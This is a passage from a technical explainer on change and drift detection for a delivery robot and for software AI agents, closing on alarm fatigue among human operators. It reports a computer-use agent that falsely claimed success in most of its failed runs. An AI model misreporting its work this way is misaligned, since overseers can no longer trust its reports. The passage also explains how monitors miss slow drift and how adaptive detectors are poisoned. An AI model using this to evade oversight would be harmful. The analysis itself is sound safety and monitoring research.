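where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio after the change. W has to climb to about the logarithm of the run length, and it climbs by D per step. For a rise of one standard deviation, D is ½. At 36,000 steps an hour, one false alarm an hour costs the robot 10.5/0.5, or about 21 steps of delay. One per eight-hour shift costs about 25. Cutting false alarms eightfold therefore costs about four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

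| Rise in score (standard deviations) | D | CUSUM delay, one false alarm an hour | CUSUM delay, one per eight-hour shift | Delay when judging each score alone, one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 84 steps | 101 steps | 4,800 steps |
| 1 | 0.5 | 21 | 25 | 820 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 47 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Halving the rise in the novelty score after a change quadruples the time it takes to detect the change, so improving the score usually helps more than improving the threshold. Adding up evidence over time matters most when changes are small.

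Setting b to the logarithm of the desired run length, 10.5, guarantees at most one false alarm an hour on average, but about 8.6 is enough here. With that lower threshold, the delays fall to about 18 and 22 steps, still four steps apart. Simulations of Shiryaev's rule by Veeravalli and Banerjee show the same pattern. For a rise of one standard deviation, the average delay was 18.6 steps when 0.056% of alarms were false and 27.6 when 0.00056% were, so reducing the share of false alarms a hundredfold added nine steps to the delay.

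With an average run length of one shift, about 63% of normal shifts would contain at least one false alarm, because false alarms arrive roughly at random. Reducing this to 1% requires an average run length of about 100 shifts, which delays detection by another nine steps.

The tradeoff also changes the earlier conclusion about base rates. In that example, a 30-step danger occurred about once in ten shifts. For about half the alarms to be true, the average run length has to be about ten shifts. By the rule, that takes only 30 steps of evidence if the danger raises the score by one standard deviation, but the alarm would go off just as the danger was ending.

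### Why real delays are longer

**Designers rarely know f₁.** A CUSUM built for a rise of one standard deviation subtracts half a standard deviation at every step, so W still tends to fall if the actual rise is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The alarm then takes about 1,000 steps, five times as long as with a CUSUM built for the smaller rise. If the fault lowers the score, as a frozen camera might, W stays near zero, so detecting it requires a second running total for falls.

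Successive scores are also correlated. If low sun raises the score by 1.5 standard deviations for three seconds, it adds about one to W at each of 30 steps, taking W well past 8.6. The detector can allow for this by using the probability of each score given the earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a proof by Tze Leung Lai that a CUSUM built this way is close to the best possible for long run lengths. But correlated scores contain less evidence. If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily as scores get further apart, a lasting rise of one standard deviation takes about 19 times as long to detect, or roughly 40 seconds.

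Engineers can set the threshold by experiment even without a model of the correlation. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds artificial histories by resampling an agent's rewards, then chooses a threshold that limits false alarms on them. It resamples whole episodes to keep the dependence within each one. This method corrects the false-alarm rate but can't recover the evidence lost by not modeling the correlation.

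As Mittag and colleagues point out, an agent helps to generate its own future inputs, so the robot's actions also change the stream. If the robot slows down when a wheel slips, the slipping stops, the score drops and W falls towards zero. Then the robot speeds up and slips again. Turning into a quieter street can change the scores even though nothing is wrong. A score based on the error in predicting the next state from the current state and action helps with both problems. But ordinary variation over an episode remains, and a running total adds it up, which may partly explain why CUSUM had the lowest average AUROC in the July benchmark.

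Finally, a danger may be over before enough evidence accumulates to raise an alarm. A two-second delay hardly matters for a worn bearing, but in that time a child may run in front of the robot and be gone. For a car, even a one-second delay in braking can be too long. No choice of b solves this when each score contains little evidence.

### Moving averages, counts and waiting times

Engineers often reduce false alarms with simpler rules, such as averaging the last few scores, requiring k of the last n to exceed a threshold, or waiting until the score has stayed high for a set time. These rules also delay detection. In the table, each rule is set to give one false alarm an hour, again with independent, normally distributed scores. The figures for the moving average and for ten of the last 20 are approximate.

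| Rule | Threshold (standard deviations) | Delay after a rise of 1 | Delay after a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high score | 4.0 | 820 steps | 4,800 steps |
| Five high scores in a row | 1.15 | 100 | 1,150 |
| Ten in a row | 0.34 | 70 | 710 |
| Ten of the last 20 | 1.1 | 30 | 300 |
| Average of the last 20 | 0.85 | 18 | 150 |
| CUSUM built for a rise of 1 | W reaches 8.6 | 18 | 96 |

Requiring ten high scores in a row works much better than relying on one, but it ignores useful information. One low score resets the count, however high the others were, and a score just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. Allowing some low scores more than halves the delay. The moving average uses the size of every score and does about as well as CUSUM when its window suits the change. It does worse for the smaller rise because its 20-step window is too short.

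Much of this ranking reverses for short, severe dangers. Suppose something raises the score by five standard deviations for three steps. The rule that needs one high score catches it almost every time, and so does CUSUM, usually by the second or third step. The moving average usually misses it. A rule that requires ten high scores in a row is almost certain to miss it, because only three scores are raised. A robot that requires high scores to persist for one second will therefore miss nearly all dangers that are much shorter, however high the score goes.

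Persistence rules work well against isolated spikes, such as those caused by a corrupted camera frame, but are less effective against glare, which can outlast the required time. A longer required time would filter out the glare, but the detector would also miss any danger that lasts no longer than the glare.

The robot can run two rules side by side, one that stops it at once for a single extreme score and CUSUM for smaller changes that last. If each rule is limited to one false alarm every two hours, the total stays at or below one an hour. This adds only 1.4 steps to CUSUM's delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation, and raises the threshold for a single score from 4.0 to 4.2.

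### Detecting a change nobody has described

The generalised likelihood ratio replaces the unknown f₁ with the version that best fits the recent scores. For a change in the average, it tries every starting time, estimates the rise from the scores since then and calculates the log-ratio for that rise. In the ten-step example, the best start is again step 6. The last five scores average 1.34, so the log-ratio is 5 × 1.34²/2, or about 4.5. CUSUM, which assumed a rise of 1, reached 4.2. The estimated rise always fits the scores at least as well as one chosen in advance, even when the scores are normal, so this method needs a higher threshold for the same run length.

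Lorden showed that, for a broad family of distributions with one unknown parameter, the extra delay becomes negligible relative to the total delay as false alarms become very rare. But the method has no simple running total, so the detector has to keep its whole history or limit itself to a recent window. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that the best window depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. The method also needs an accurate formula for normal scores.

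**Test martingales** avoid that formula by treating detection as gambling. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the next score will rank unusually high among normal scores. If p is the share of normal scores below it, a bet of size η multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + η(p − ½).

While nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bet is fair and the money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever turning £1 into £100 with such bets to 1%. An alarm set at £100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the robot runs. If every new score ranked at the 90th percentile and η were 1, the money would grow by 40% a step and reach £100 in 14 steps.

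Conformal test martingales get p by ranking each score among earlier ones, and the standard version adds every new score to the comparison set. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) explain in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that after a change, the altered scores enter this set and gradually make later ones look ordinary. Comparing with a fixed set of normal scores prevents this, but any finite set is slightly unrepresentative, and bets could build up large winnings from that error alone. Their method, which builds on earlier work by Shaer and co-workers, makes a deduction from each bet to compensate. With 10,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, a simple version of the deduction cancels any gain from a change that moves the average rank by less than about 1.4 percentage points. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a rise of about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

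Skipping this correction weakens the guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one fixed reference set to monitor programs that screen for unsafe content. It checks its limit on false alarms only on test streams of particular lengths and does not prove that the limit holds.

**E-detectors**, which Shin and colleagues introduced, control the average run length instead. Suppose a new gambler arrives at every step with £1 and places fair bets that behaviour is no longer normal. After n steps, the gamblers have brought in £n between them, so their combined money averages at most £n while nothing has changed. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches £36,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least 36,000 steps on average. The proof is little more than this argument, and it doesn't require scores to be independent or identically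 distributed, only that each bet is fair given what came before.

Let L be the factor by which a bet multiplies money at the current step. The total then follows

Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

If L is the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀, tracking the gamblers' total wealth is the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, while CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler. In the ten-step example, the richest gambler arrived at step 6 and has £67 by step 10, when the whole group has £251. With the same threshold in pounds, a detector that tracks the total always raises the alarm at least as soon as one that tracks the richest gambler. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend using the total when engineers can't work out a tighter threshold for CUSUM.

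One test of the method used points differences from basketball games, which are hard to describe with a standard distribution. The only assumptions were that the Cleveland Cavaliers' average difference had been −1 or lower and that no difference exceeded 80 points. The goal was to detect a rise in the average to above +1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

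Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is stricter than setting a minimum average run length, and it lengthens the detection delay. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must then grow with the logarithm of the time before the change. For a robot that had worked 100 normal shifts, this would add about 34 steps to the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation. Their method comes close to the minimum possible delay. An earlier method's median delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal samples, because its gambler kept losing money on pointless bets. In tests with simulated data and corrupted photographs, the new method detected changes two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples. A minimum average run length better suits a robot that resumes work after a false alarm, since it has little reason to accept a longer delay for the stricter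 guarantee.

All of these methods still need a good score. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a measure chosen in advance may have almost no power if the change goes in a different direction. For example, the missing drain cover from an earlier section scored like any other puddle, so no betting method using that score would detect it.

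A detector can also raise alarms that are correct but unhelpful. Many agents plan with a learned model of their environment, and *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a single learned model is almost certainly wrong somewhere. With enough data, the monitor can be expected to raise an alarm even when the environment is behaving normally. The paper instead tests whether the environment lies outside a set of plausible models. *WATCH* (2025) adjusts to mild changes in a model's inputs as they happen and aims to reserve its alarms for harmful ones. Both approaches should reduce nuisance alarms, but they will miss a dangerous change if the model set or the adjustment covers it.

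### Software agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to an AI agent that operates a computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 desktop tasks, and in 64 of those failures it ended by claiming success. At each step, the monitor combines six signals, including the number of words or word fragments the agent writes, how surprising the next screen is, and phrases such as "going in circles". It then uses CUSUM to add up the combined scores across steps, with a threshold set using successful runs alone. The monitor looks for failing runs rather than novelty as such, but it faces the same tradeoff between quick detection and false alarms.

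| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught | Median steps left when the alarm came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 |

At the 10% limit, the monitor caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught 22% on browser tasks and none on media-player or document tasks. In the failures it missed, the agent typically finished quickly, repeated itself little and confidently claimed success.

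*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares a detector that accumulates evidence across steps with one that judges each step alone, using 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults. The accumulating detector's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points higher when nine or more steps remained. In a separate collection of 771 failed runs by other researchers' agents, 61% ended within three steps of the mistake, and neither detector caught any of those. Only 7% continued for nine or more steps after it. For most of these failures, a check before each risky action would be more useful than a faster accumulating detector.

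Thresholds also transfer poorly between agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model but kept the same threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. Dubey calibrated a detector on one language model and applied it to another doing the same tasks, where the detector flagged 75% of normal runs. Its AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, but rose to 0.89 after recalibration on the second model's normal runs. A run-length guarantee therefore applies to only one version of an agent, and engineers need to recalibrate on new normal runs after each update.

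Software agents also act at irregular intervals, which can break a detector that measures time in seconds. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed 20 recorded debugging runs through a monitor whose running total rose with signs of trouble and faded with a half-life of 150 seconds. When actions were a second apart, the total crossed the threshold in every run and stayed above it, but it never reached the threshold when the same actions were 150 seconds or more apart. A CUSUM that subtracted a fixed amount per action raised identical alarms at every speed. This difference doesn't show up with the delivery robot, which takes a steady ten steps a second, but it would with an agent that sometimes waits minutes for a person's approval.

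## Gradual change and detectors that learn to ignore it

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers calibrate its detector in June and set the threshold four standard deviations above the average score, which gives about one false alarm an hour. By November, low sun and fallen leaves have raised the average by one standard deviation, and the same threshold gives about 49 alarms an hour. A rise of two standard deviations would give about 820. Strictly speaking, most of these are nuisance alarms rather than false alarms, because the robot never trained among fallen leaves, but they stop the robot just as often as false alarms would.

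If the detector instead recalculates its average from recent scores, it avoids the extra alarms that a fixed average causes as the world changes. But the robot's tyres have also been wearing down since June, and the detector will treat the longer skids as normal along with the leaves, so it can miss wear that it should report.

### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Abrupt drift happens suddenly, as when workers replace asphalt with gravel overnight. Gradual drift, such as tyre wear, builds up in steps too small to notice. Recurring drift brings back conditions the robot has met before, such as leaves each autumn or the crowd outside a school at half past three. Below, "drift" alone means gradual drift.

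The July benchmark by Mittag and colleagues included an abrupt change, like a shifting payload, and a gradual one, like a joint that stiffens as its lubricant runs out. The time-series detector took 27 steps on average to raise an alarm when the lander's movements grew all at once, and 81 when they grew over 200 steps. The start of a gradual fault closely resembles normal flight, so even a detector with a fixed reference tends to take longer to detect it. PEDM had the best AUROC for the gradual fault but took 326 of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. That delay came mainly from its high threshold, which made it almost as slow for the abrupt fault.

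Recurring drift calls for keeping data longer. A reference that covers a whole year includes the autumn leaves, but it also widens the range of normal scores in every season, so the detector would miss a skid in July if it was typical of wet leaves. Separate references for each season avoid this, but each is based on less data, and the robot has to work through one autumn before it has a reference for the next.

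### The blind spot of a moving baseline

A common way to update a reference is an exponential moving average. At each step, the baseline moves a fraction λ of the way to the new score. Suppose the score rises by s at every step, and ignore random noise for now. If the gap between score and baseline is g, the baseline closes λg of it and the score then moves another s away, so the next gap is

(1 − λ)g + s.

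The gap stops growing when the two movements cancel, at λg = s, or

g = s/λ.

If λ is 0.01 and the detector raises an alarm at a gap of three standard deviations, a drift slower than 0.03 standard deviations per step will never trigger it. A drift just below that limit adds up to almost 300 standard deviations over 10,000 steps, which the robot completes in 17 minutes.

Noise makes the limit inexact, because a chance fluctuation can raise a score above the threshold even when the gap alone would not. The table assumes normally distributed noise and gives all drifts and gaps in standard deviations.

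| Drift per step | Lasting gap | Total drift after 10,000 steps | Steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.19% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 2.3% |
| 0.03 | 3 | 300 | 50% |

The second row might represent a slow puncture. After 17 minutes the score is ten standard deviations from where it started, yet the detector flags hardly more steps than on a normal day. In the third row, an operator may well notice the extra alarms, but they come no faster when the total reaches 1,000 than when it was 10.

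Abrupt changes do set off the alarm, but it stops once the baseline catches up, even if the fault remains. After a jump of ten standard deviations, the gap falls below three within 120 steps, or 12 seconds.

A smaller λ shrinks the blind spot but makes the baseline slower to accept harmless change. Suppose tyre wear raises the score by ten standard deviations over 90 shifts. To report the wear by then, the detector needs a λ of about one in eight million, which makes the baseline lag by about 28 shifts. Leaves that raise the score by five standard deviations over three weeks would then set off the alarm too. Because the leaves raise the score faster than the wear does, no λ lets the detector accept the leaves and still report the wear.

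A detector that also updates its estimate of the scores' spread misses even more of the gradual drift. *RDumb++* (2026) detects drift in image classifiers that keep adapting while in use. It computes the divergence between a classifier's current predictions and a reference, subtracts the divergence's moving average and divides by a moving estimate of its standard deviation. This suits abrupt changes, such as a switch from foggy images to frosty ones. But if the divergence climbed steadily, it would stay above its moving average by a gap g, which would also raise the estimated standard deviation from σ to about √(σ² + g²). The standardised gap, g/√(σ² + g²), is always below 1, so once the averages had settled, steady drift at any speed would not reach a threshold of 3.

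A sliding window has a similar weakness, since the average of the last 199 scores lags behind a steady drift exactly as far as a moving average with λ = 0.01. *LargeMonitor* (2026) describes images with a large pretrained vision model, so the description stays stable while the monitored system keeps learning. It then compares new images with a window of recent ones and declares a shift when their similarity stays below its recent level. The stable description removes one source of drift, but the window still moves, so a slow enough change in the images should go undetected.

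### Deliberate and accidental poisoning

An attacker can exploit a detector that learns from recent data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this in *Antidote*, using detectors that model normal traffic on a computer network and flag departures from it. Attackers who tampered with the training data substantially increased their chance of escaping detection later. Tampering gradually helps the attacker, because a small change in each round of training attracts little attention and widens what the next round accepts as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues also built a defence that makes the fitted model less sensitive to outliers.

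*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* proves limits on poisoning attacks against a detector that measures distance from a continually updated average. An unconstrained attacker can poison the detector effectively, but outside constraints, such as a limit on the false-positive rate or on the attacker's share of the traffic, can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. These constraints offer less protection against worn tyres on a robot, because the wear affects every reading the robot takes.

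A detector that is retrained on its own recent data can learn to ignore a fault even without an attacker. Suppose the robot's engineers refit the detector each month on all of last month's shifts. A fault that grows slowly enough enters the training data before it reaches the threshold. Leaving out the flagged steps doesn't help, because the drift never produced many flags, and it also raises the false alarm rate over time. If each threshold is the 99th percentile of last month's unflagged scores, the detector at first flags 1% of normal steps. The next threshold is the 99th percentile of the remaining 99%, so the detector then flags 1.99%. After ten such updates, it flags more than 10%, even if nothing in the world has changed.

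Some systems deliberately train on novel inputs. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) uses a novelty detector to choose samples for further training, so that the model concentrates on inputs that have shifted. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026), a classifier receives new classes in batches and has to flag each batch as novel before learning it, then recognise it as familiar afterwards. That is reasonable when somebody supplies the right answers for the new class. But suppose the delivery robot retrains its predictive model on recordings from a flooded underpass. The model will learn how water slows the wheels, its errors will shrink, and the detector will stop flagging floods even though the reward still contains nothing about them.

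A model that adapts without labels can also fail completely. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that keep adjusting to new images. One popular method, TENT, changes the model to make its predictions more confident. When the team made the model adapt too fast on slightly noisy photographs, it soon assigned every image to the same class. A detector with a fixed threshold for low confidence could miss this failure, because TENT tends to raise confidence whether or not the predictions are right.

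### Keeping an old reference

The simplest remedy is to run a second detector, with its reference frozen in June, beside the adaptive one. The adaptive detector stops the robot when something changes suddenly. The frozen one measures how far conditions have drifted since June and triggers an inspection when the drift passes a set limit. An inspection each autumn is far less disruptive than 49 stops an hour, but somebody has to work out whether leaves or tyres caused the drift.

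Adding up the gaps between each new value and the moving baseline, as CUSUM does, recovers the drift that the baseline had hidden, including the harmless part. Each step moves the baseline by λ times the gap, so the sum of the gaps equals the baseline's total movement divided by λ.

*WATCH* adjusts to mild changes in a model's inputs by reweighting its calibration data. When a monitor of the inputs alone detects a change, *WATCH* stops adding to this data and gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. Its main monitor raises an alarm if this reweighting can't account for the model's errors. In a test with small photographs, a standard monitor quickly raised an alarm when fewer than half the images were slightly brightened. *WATCH* did not, but it did raise one when 70% were severely brightened.

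The two monitors also help with diagnosis. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data. If only the main one does, the same inputs probably now lead to different outcomes, as would happen if the robot's brakes were failing on ordinary pavement. This requires knowing the true outcomes. If the robot is predicting its own next state, it knows them because it observes that state a tenth of a second later.

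### A cap on total movement

Engineers can also let the baseline move but cap how far it can go. If it can rise at most five standard deviations above its June value, and the alarm goes off at three above the baseline, the detector will report any drift that takes the score more than eight above the June value. The slow puncture in the table would reach that point in about 13 minutes. Harmless drift beyond the cap will again cause too many alarms, and the detector can still learn to ignore a danger that stays below the cap.

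Dust in a smoke detector's sensor slowly raises its reading, so many detectors compensate by raising their alarm threshold. Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda explain that the European standards limit this rise to a factor of 1.6. A fire that would set off an uncompensated detector after four hours must set off a compensated one within about 6.4 hours. The standards don't require an alarm for fires that develop more slowly, and the two engineers warn that a five-hour fire could go undetected indefinitely.

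They also describe a problem with recurring drift. A detector may adjust to the smoke and dust of a busy working day and then be too insensitive at night, because the standards don't require it to reverse the compensation. Both engineers work for Xtralis, which sells detectors without drift compensation, so they have a commercial interest in this criticism. But *Detector sensitivity fluctuation compensation problems with the European Standard EN 54-7* (2015) also calls for new provisions on detectors with drift compensation.

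The standards let testers assess slow fires by analysing the detector's software, because they consider very slow smoke tests impractical. Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda built a small rig that held a faint level of smoke nearly steady for 16 hours, and argue that testers should both analyse the software and run physical tests. The equivalent test for the robot is much easier to run. Engineers can add a slow rise to recorded scores, replay them through the detector at several speeds, and find the slowest drift it reports.

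### Updating only on checked data

A third approach is to add new data to the reference only after a person has checked it. The checker can put harmless flagged steps back, which prevents the spiral of falling thresholds, and can keep out steps they recognise as dangerous. Checking takes a lot of time, though. Someone who checked one step in 1,000 would have 288 to review after every shift.

Checking can also miss gradual change if people compare each month only with the one before. Tyres that look much like last month's may look very different from June's, so the checker needs the June recordings too. Some changes don't show in recordings at all, and measuring the stopping distance would reveal worn tyres better than any number of camera images.

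### Testing for harm instead of change

If the leaves don't affect how well the robot does its job, there may be no reason to report them. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) therefore test whether a model's errors have increased, regardless of how much its inputs have changed. They call a shift benign if the increase stays within a user-chosen tolerance ε, and harmful otherwise.

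The test needs an upper bound U on the model's original error rate and a lower bound L on its average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when

L > U + ε.

Suppose a model got 10% of 1,000 labelled cases wrong in its original tests. U might then be about 12.5%, so with a tolerance of 5 percentage points the alarm goes off once L exceeds 17.5%. The bounds allow for repeated checking, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even if conditions keep drifting.

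In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and allowed a 10-point increase in errors. Only shifting and distorting the digits along a random direction was consistently harmful, although this was arguably the mildest change to the human eye. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A change detector could reasonably have flagged every one of these distortions.

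Under drift, the test uses the average error over the whole period since deployment, so it reacts slowly after a long period of low error. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 cases, the average takes another 3,333 cases to rise by 5 percentage points. If the jump comes after 100,000 cases, it takes 33,333. To get around this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then covers only the average run length before a false alarm.

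Small increases in error take longest to detect, and a gradual fault starts with an increase near zero. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its own harm test depends inversely on the size of the increase. The delay also depends on the type of false-alarm guarantee. In experiments with abrupt harmful changes and a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, *WATCH* detected the change after 116 to 190 cases, while direct tracking of errors took 537 to 803. When both methods controlled only the average run length, most of the difference disappeared, and on one of the three datasets they were equally fast.

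All this assumes that somebody finds out which cases went wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second model to predict the first one's errors and counts how often the prediction is high. The second model predicted the size of errors poorly, but it only needs to rank cases roughly. In tests with artificial shifts, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. With census data from other states and later years, it caught only 48% of harmful shifts, but only 2% of its alarms were false.

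Its limit on false alarms holds if good predictions that look bad don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this condition doesn't always hold exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. Bad predictions that look good don't break the limit, but they cause missed alarms. A novel danger is likely to produce such predictions because the error predictor learned from old mistakes.

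Schirmer and colleagues extended this approach to models that keep adapting. Their monitor treats low confidence as a sign of error, and after each update it resets the confidence threshold using the same 1,000 labelled images from before deployment. It compares the estimated errors with the original model's, so slow deterioration doesn't shift the baseline. The monitor detected the collapse into a single class soon after it happened. On satellite images from successive years, where errors rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance, it raised no alarm. It too relies on an assumption about how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which nobody can check without labels. The team says its delays may be too long where a late alarm is much more harmful than a false one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026)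 likewise measures harm against a fixed nominal error rate, so harm tests still use a frozen reference, but for errors instead of inputs.

### Who can approve a drifted state

A harm test needs a measure of harm, which for a classifier is usually the share of wrong answers. For an agent, the obvious measure is a fall in the designed reward, but that reward may itself be wrong in unfamiliar states.

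Suppose the robot earns reward for fast deliveries and loses some whenever its bumper touches a person. Over two years, several care homes open along its route. More of the people it passes use walking frames, and some step into the road to let it by. The robot touches nobody and delivers on time, so its reward stays high and a harm test based on the reward detects no harm. A novelty detector with a frozen reference might at least report that the pavement looks different. An adaptive one would have gradually updated its reference to include the change, so it would report nothing.

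Inverse reward design treats a designed reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. This explains the problem with updating a detector's reference, which makes new states count as familiar before anyone has considered whether the reward suits them. The engineers could therefore keep two records. One is the range of scores that counts as statistically normal, which can follow the seasons automatically. The other is the list of conditions in which they trust the reward, which should grow only after a person has looked at the new conditions and either confirmed or changed the reward.

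It is less clear who that person should be. The engineers know what the reward contains but may never have walked the route. Remote operators see the route, but mostly when the robot has stopped. The people who step into the road know about the problem but aren't involved unless somebody asks them. A reviewer should probably judge recorded shifts by what happened on the pavement, without seeing the reward, since a high reward could make a bad shift look acceptable.

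Such a review cannot rule out a rare disaster, even if it covers a few hundred shifts without a problem. The approval also goes out of date as conditions keep changing. If the engineers reset the frozen reference at each approval, they can use it to measure how far conditions have moved since a person last checked the reward, and schedule the next review by that distance.

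## How people respond to frequent false alarms

When the delivery robot stops and calls its remote operator, the outcome depends on how the operator responds. An operator who has already answered 50 false alarms that morning, all set off by murals and patches of glare, may not treat the next call like the first.

Alarm fatigue occurs when people become less responsive after hearing many alarms, most of them false or irrelevant. They may respond more slowly, respond to only some alarms, ignore nearly all of them, or switch the detector off. A slow response does little harm if the robot can wait safely. Switching the detector off removes all its protection, and often the record of what it would have caught.

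### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the alarms from patient monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

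Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can disturb the signal enough to set off an alarm for a deadly rhythm. Many of the true alarms needed no response either, much like a robot's nuisance alarms. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

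The hospital had added to the noise by turning several of the manufacturer's silent messages into audible alarms. One of these was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can persist. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding that alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. Similarly, a robot could call its operator once when it reaches the fountain, instead of at every flagged step beside it.

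The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. To illustrate the consequences, Drew and colleagues cite a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. One death can't show how often this happens, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

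### Responding to a share of the alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding laboratory task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

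Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, but someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

Matching is far worse when alarms are rarely true and misses are very harmful. In the earlier example, one of the robot's alarms in 1,050 was true, and a miss did as much harm as 10,000 needless stops, so it was best to respond to every alarm. An operator who matched their response rate to the share of true alarms would respond to one alarm in 1,050. The detector would raise 274 true alarms in 100 shifts, but the operator would respond to a true one only about once in 380 shifts. This extrapolates a long way from the laboratory,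 where far more of the alarms were true.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, looked more closely at individuals. In the first of four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies while deciding whether to rework containers that an alarm system had flagged. They knew what share of the alarms was true, from 10% to 90% depending on the group, but could not check a particular alarm.

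In the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all when 70% or 90% were true. Students at the lower levels used different strategies, although their average response rates looked like matching, which means responding to about the same share of alarms as are true. Of the 35 students for whom at most 50% of alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

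Ignoring alarms was a reasonable choice in this experiment when most were false. Students lost two points whether they missed a bad container or reworked a good one, and ignoring alarms left them more time for the other task. It would be a mistake for an operator whose robot might drive into a flood, because missing a real alarm would do far more harm than responding to a false one.

In the second experiment, students could check an alarm against other data, which took time away from their other task. This greatly reduced the number of alarms they ignored. The benefit remained when checking took more effort, but adding a further task affected it.

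### False alarms and misses

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action when it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and required mental arithmetic. Some students had no alarm, and others had one that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure.

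| Alarm system | Alarms | Share true | Time to report a failure | Time when the alarm sounded for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | n/a | 0.82 s | n/a |
| Perfect | 40 | 100% | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 72 | 56% | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 8 | 100% | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. Students with the miss-prone system responded to its few alarms as fast as those with the perfect one. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 93% of true alarms, but also 35% of false ones. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm.

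False alarms also reduced reliance. The system that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. But on trials with no alarm and no failure, they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect system, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge.

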